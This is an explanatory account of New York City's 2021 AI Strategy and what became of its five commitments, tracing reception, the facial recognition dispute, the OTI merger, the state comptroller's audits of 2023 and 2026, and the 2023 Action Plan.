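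Any city agency could already buy academic research through Town+Gown, a programme that the Department of Design and Construction had set up in 2009. The programme held a master contract with fifteen academic institutions, so agencies could commission work from their faculty without negotiating a new contract. It dealt with the "built environment", but the department interpreted this broadly enough to include technology, so an agency could have commissioned at least some AI research straight away.

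NYC CTO also looked to Austin, Texas, where the city government had slowed negotiations with the University of Texas by treating research agreements like ordinary business contracts. The two then signed a master agreement that set the basic terms for data sharing and intellectual property, so they only had to negotiate the details of each project. Projects under the agreement included choosing the best times for lane closures and using video to assess pedestrian safety. NYC CTO gave no figures for the time saved.

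New York's most ambitious partnership, a planned NYC Center for Responsible AI, had stalled. In May 2019 the New York City Economic Development Corporation, which promotes business in the city, asked for proposals to run the centre, in which the city and its partners planned to invest up to $7 million. (New York University has a separate centre with almost the same name.) The centre would have had a laboratory for developing ethical practices, projects to test safe ways of sharing data, courses for students and professionals, and space for companies that used AI for social good. The corporation was discussing proposals when the pandemic began, and then paused the procurement "until further notice" for budget reasons. NYC CTO described the plan at length in the strategy, but did not include reviving it among the strategy's opportunities or commitments.

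The strategy proposed cheaper steps instead. A central team could match agencies with universities, including community colleges and departments outside technology. The city could also bring in more outside experts for short projects and offer rooms where local researchers could follow international AI conferences together.

### Business, education and the workforce

New York already had many programmes that taught computing, but they were not always connected. In 2015 the Department of Education began working to bring computer science to every school by 2025, with an emphasis on girls and on Black and Latino students. Since 2017 the City University of New York, a public system of 25 colleges and schools, had doubled the number of technology bachelor's degrees it awarded, with the city's help. People from industry also taught courses there, including ones on machine learning and AI ethics.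 NYC CTO wanted clearer paths from these courses to jobs, and more retraining for people already at work. It did not report how many graduates had found jobs in AI.

The strategy reproduced figures from the Center for an Urban Future, a New York think tank, showing that some groups were more likely than others to hold the jobs that machines could most easily take over.

| Group | Share of all workers | Share of workers in highly automatable jobs |
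|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 24.4% | 41.4% |
| Black | 18.5% | 19.6% |
| Asian | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| White | 40.3% | 21.9% |

The NYC CTO summarised the estimates by saying that people of colour more often held highly automatable jobs. That is true, but the difference is very large for Hispanic workers and only about one percentage point for Black and Asian workers. A retraining programme for "people of colour" in general could easily miss the group most at risk. The estimates date from before text generators could do much office work, so they are a poor guide to who is most exposed now.

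The city knew little about how private companies were using AI or how it was affecting jobs. NYC CTO proposed collecting data regularly, perhaps through the city's own survey or an addition to a federal one. This would have been valuable because measuring later changes requires an early baseline. The need was more urgent than it seemed in October 2021, because generative AI came into wide use a little over a year later.

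The lack of information also makes it harder to protect people. A job applicant may never find out that a program rejected them, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss many cases. NYC CTO suggested pairing technical offices with the city agencies that already enforced consumer protection and employment discrimination laws. This was realistic because it relied on existing powers. But NYC CTO also urged caution about the side effects of regulation, and it did not name any business practice for the agencies to investigate first.

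### The five commitments

The strategy's closing page, "Next Steps", is weaker than the findings before it. It leaves out the citywide data strategy, the AI rider and the regular review of systems in use. It sets no deadlines or budgets for its commitments and assigns them only to "the City" as a whole, so no particular official would have to answer for a delay.

In the table, an action is checkable if someone could later establish whether it had happened.

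| Commitment | Checkable actions | Promises to explore, continue or improve |
|---|---|---|
| "Modernize the City's data infrastructure" | None | "Continue to work to identify common agency pain points"; work on data standards and usability; address digital rights "where relevant" |
| "Identify and pursue beneficial areas to use AI" | "Convene agencies that are already using AI" to share lessons; select several agencies for an internal review | None |
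| "Strengthen City capacity to ensure effective and responsible use of AI" | "Conduct a public engagement process on this Strategy"; identify policy areas suited to experiments; develop strategies for staff training | "Explore opportunities to pilot participatory and other approaches" |
| "Grow productive external partnerships" | Convene agency staff with experience of research partnerships; formulate a citywide approach | Consider setting up new ways to work with outside groups |
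| "Protect New Yorkers' digital rights and foster equitable opportunity across the ecosystem" | None | "Explore opportunities to develop or leverage data" on AI and local jobs; engage stakeholders on the future of work; "further develop" how the city protects digital rights |

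## How the strategy was received and what was carried out

Most public comment in the autumn of 2021 was favourable, but much of it came from experts who had a connection to the strategy and so weren't independent. Hendrix reported that DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the United States, called it "a major step forward". Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, considered it a good starting point for policymakers and hoped its thoughtfulness would carry over into implementation. Mutale Nkonde of the group AI for the People called it "an important step". NYC CTO had consulted Chowdhury's team and Nkonde's group, and Brandie Nonnecke, who also commented favourably, had reviewed the text.

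Wray reported that the city's press release included support from officials in Amsterdam, Barcelona, London, San Jose and Singapore. The coordinator of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights said the strategy showed other cities the way forward.

In Government Technology's *Can NYC Build an Ethical Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem?*, Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, called the strategy "fascinating and very heartening" and praised the range of people who had helped shape it, from start-ups to human rights activists. Hunt is not among the contributors whom NYC CTO thanked, and her university is not on its list of organisations consulted. That list includes no labour union, so her praise for the range of people involved was a little generous.

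Deffenbaugh was more reserved in the business newspaper Crain's. The article's headline was about regulations, but Deffenbaugh noted that the strategy "stops short of recommending any direct policies".

### The dispute over facial recognition

The harshest critic was Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. Cahn accused the city of "whitewashing biased technology", including the police department's facial recognition, and said the strategy seemed "far more focused on good PR than good government". Cahn's group was campaigning for a ban on government use of facial recognition. In July 2021 it had sued the police, saying they had withheld records that would show whether the software was biased by race or gender.

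In a passage on government uses of AI, NYC CTO acknowledged that the police department uses facial recognition "to identify suspects" and other systems to find patterns in crime. But it had said a page earlier that such descriptions "do not evaluate or discuss the impacts of these uses", and it next described projects against lead poisoning and school dropout. A footnote in the Primer says, without mentioning the police, that facial recognition has performed poorly on dark-skinned people, especially women, and that training on more representative data appears to help considerably.

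The omission was serious, though "whitewashing" is too strong a word if it means concealment. NYC CTO had consulted the police department, so it could at least have reported whether anyone had carried out a disaggregated evaluation of the city's most disputed AI system, as its own Primer recommends.

Wray found a statement on the department's website that nobody had ever been arrested solely because of a facial recognition search. This does not answer Cahn's charge, because even if detectives always need more evidence for an arrest, a false match can still turn an innocent person into a suspect, and this may happen more often to some groups than to others. Without published error rates, outsiders had no local figures to settle the argument.

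### What happened when the mayor changed

NYC CTO had eleven weeks to start on its commitments, and it probably did not get far. In its report on 2021, NYC CTO recorded the strategy's publication and some of the praise for it, but no meeting, agency review or public session that followed. The office had little reason to leave achievements out of an annual report. It did list such work for its Internet of Things strategy, including a group for agencies to share experience, an inventory of devices and more public outreach. But that strategy came out in March, which gave the office nine months to act on it.

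Eric Adams became mayor in January 2022 and merged the city's technology and data teams into the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). NYC CTO stopped being a separate office, and its leader's title, chief technology officer, went to Matthew Fraser, the head of OTI. The AMPO post ended at the same time. Neal Parikh was still director of AI in December 2021, but OTI advertised for a new director of AI and machine learning in January 2023 and was still recruiting that October, Wray reported.

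The merger broke up the group that had written the strategy, but one of that group's main weaknesses had been that NYC CTO could only advise other agencies. OTI had new authority to set policy for the whole city government, so it was in a better position to carry out the commitments if it chose to.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In February 2023, the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's AI governance between January 2019 and November 2022. The auditors examined a sample of agencies that included the police and the departments of education and buildings. They found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). According to a later summary by the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, agencies had to report certain uses of AI every year but had no rules or guidance on using it.

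The buildings department told the auditors that it had no AI policies because it did not use AI. But it allowed the inspectors who check the facades of taller buildings to use AI tools to look for defects, in addition to inspecting by hand. According to the Forum, it did not require them to disclose whether they had used the tools. A policy that covers only the software an agency runs itself would not apply to these inspectors.

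The audit period continued for a year after the strategy came out. NYC CTO had advised agencies to learn the limits of their systems and keep checking them. The audit is good evidence that this advice had not become city policy by late 2022.

DiNapoli's office recommended that the city adopt a unified framework for AI, identify gaps in its policies and put effective policies in place. OTI published its Action Plan eight months later. The plan dealt with many of the same problems, but the timing alone does not show that the audit prompted it.

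### The Action Plan of 2023

*The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, 2023) contains 37 actions in seven initiatives, which cover governance, outside relationships, public engagement, staff skills, support for AI projects, purchasing, and keeping the plan up to date. Most of the actions have deadlines, unlike the 2021 commitments. The office gave itself three months to set up a steering committee, for example, and two years to write contract standards for AI. It also promised to report its progress every year.

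OTI wrote that the strategy had "identified key areas for future city work" and that the Action Plan built on the strategy's interviews. It also adapted its definition of AI from the strategy's. By then, the city had put the adapted definition into its guidance on which algorithmic tools agencies must report, so wording that was not binding in 2021 had gained some practical force. OTI did not list the five commitments or say what had become of them.

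The Action Plan is also narrower than the strategy, covering only the city government's own use of AI. It leaves improvements to city data, private companies' use of AI and the effects on jobs to other programmes, and so omits most of the first and last of the 2021 commitments.

In its first *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024), OTI wrote that it had begun or completed 30 of the 37 actions, but the report's list of statuses shows 32. The second report (2025) gives a total of 35, which matches its list.

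| Status of the 37 actions | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24 | 27 |
| In progress | 8 | 8 |
| Not begun | 5 | 2 |

These figures overstate the plan's progress. Several completed actions only required OTI to "explore" something, while some of the most important actions were not complete. After two years, OTI had drafted a process for assessing the risks of AI projects and tried it on several of them, but had not finished it. Its work on monitoring systems already in use was also unfinished. OTI had first promised to complete contract standards within two years, but later promised only to start them. NYC CTO had suggested regular reviews and standard contract terms in 2021.

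### The second audit and a new mayor

Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026. City & State reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) that, by late August, OTI had not produced its own vision or any new guidance for agencies under his administration. McDonough (2026) reported in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that Mamdani, who avoids AI himself, faced calls both to expand its use and to restrict it. In September, Edwards (2026) quoted the mayor's description "incredibly alarming" in *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*, but found that he was not specific about what the city could do.

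On 27 August 2026, DiNapoli's office published a follow-up audit. It found that, as of April, the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun work on risk assessment. But it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. It also had no requirements for approving tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Agencies took part in risk assessments voluntarily and decided for themselves what to report.

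The audit is a useful check on OTI's progress reports. The audit and the reports both credit the city with a steering committee and preliminary guidance, but the auditors looked for rules that agencies had to follow and found few. An OTI spokesperson replied that the office was reviewing the recommendations, and pointed out that its latest annual report, in March, had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The longer list is welcome, but agencies may simply have reported more of the tools they already had.

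The lack of a complaints process is especially striking because the 2019 order had made complaints one of AMPO's duties. In 2025, the City Council passed laws requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The administration was supposed to create the office by June 2026. City Hall told City & State in July that the budget included six positions for it, but had announced nothing further by late August. The new office would take over much of AMPO's old work on a firmer legal basis, since a mayor cannot repeal a law by executive order.

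### What became of the commitments

The table compares the main promises of 2021 with what the city later recorded. "Undocumented" means the Action Plan and its two progress reports do not record the promised action. OTI credited the strategy with interviews and a definition, but with none of the later actions in the table.

| Promise in the strategy | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Improve data standards and usability | Done later in another form, through a data governance programme |
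| Bring together agencies already using AI | Done later in another form, through regular meetings run by OTI |
| Select several agencies for an internal review | Undocumented; OTI did assess agencies' needs for the Action Plan |
| Hold a public engagement process on the strategy | Dropped in that form; OTI later held sessions on AI in general |
| Identify policy areas suited to experiments | Undocumented |
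| Develop strategies for staff training | Done later in another form |
| Formulate a citywide approach to research partnerships | Undocumented; OTI worked with some researchers |
| Explore data on AI and local jobs | Undocumented; outside the Action Plan's scope |
| Further develop the protection of digital rights | Partly done later, mostly through Council laws |

**Data infrastructure.** By October 2023, the city's Office of Data Analytics had created a programme in which groups of agencies agree on standards that make their data easier to use and combine. This is close to what NYC CTO wanted, but OTI attributed the programme to its own 2022 strategic plan. The work seems to have been incomplete, because the 2026 audit found that OTI still had no procedures to ensure the quality of data in AI systems.

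**Uses of AI.** OTI set up a group of agency technology leaders who met quarterly to present their AI projects. In 2025 it opened the group to staff in other roles and renamed it the AI Collaborative. The group closely resembles the exchange of lessons that NYC CTO had promised, but it came at least two years later than it could have. OTI had not yet begun its planned work on adapting successful projects for other agencies.

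The city also found new uses for AI without waiting for these arrangements. In October 2023, it launched a trial chatbot to help business owners find information from more than 2,000 city web pages. OTI did not publish its first guidance on generative AI until early 2024. The strategy had called for agencies to identify their questions and needs before expanding their use of AI, but the city released the chatbot to the public first. The launch is therefore poor evidence that the city followed the strategy's approach.

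OTI held several listening sessions in the Action Plan's first year to learn residents' priorities for AI. These were an improvement on the 2021 consultation, but they came too late to affect the strategy. OTI's progress report does not describe what residents asked for or what the city changed as a result. In October 2025, a year after the original deadline, OTI was still working on its guidance for agencies on involving the public.

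OTI also surveyed agencies' needs for AI skills and, by October 2025, had developed new material to teach all city staff the basics of AI. The Primer had offered officials such an introduction four years earlier, but it was too long and technical for most staff, and the spread of generative AI also made a new introduction reasonable. Still, OTI did not present the new material as a continuation of the Primer.

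Later practice matched the strategy most closely in research partnerships. In 2025, OTI reported that it was working on AI policy with researchers at New York University and The New School, together with Town+Gown, the research programme that NYC CTO had presented as a model. OTI may have taken the idea from the strategy, but Town+Gown was much older, and OTI did not explain its choice. It had also set up a network of outside advisers from universities, companies and civic groups.

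The Action Plan mentions courses and internships that prepare New Yorkers for technology jobs, but not a survey of how AI was affecting local employment. The city may therefore have missed its chance to collect early baseline data.

More happened on digital rights, mainly because of the Council. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires annual reporting on agencies' algorithmic tools, so the reports continued after the AMPO post ended. But the first report came out under the 2019 order, before NYC CTO published the strategy.

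Local Law 144 of 2021 comes closest to fulfilling the strategy's promise to protect workers. Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions must tell candidates, have the tools audited for bias and publish the results, which gives applicants some of the information they would need to challenge a decision. But Deffenbaugh reported that the bill was already before the Council when the strategy came out, so the law cannot have originated with the strategy. Enforcement has also been weak. A state audit found inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and errors in the city's own checks, and the department responsible promised to improve, according to the consultancy DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

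The Action Plan also cites a 2022 settlement by the city's Commission on Human Rights that dealt with "algorithmic bias". The commission used existing powers, as the strategy had suggested, but OTI did not link the case to the strategy.

A bill that the Council passed in November 2026 may further protect consumers by banning surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set different prices for different customers. Tissera (2026), in *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council*, reported that the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, sponsored the bill and rejected objections from companies such as Uber. The bill fits the 2021 promise to develop consumers' digital rights, but it came five years later and from a different branch of the city government.
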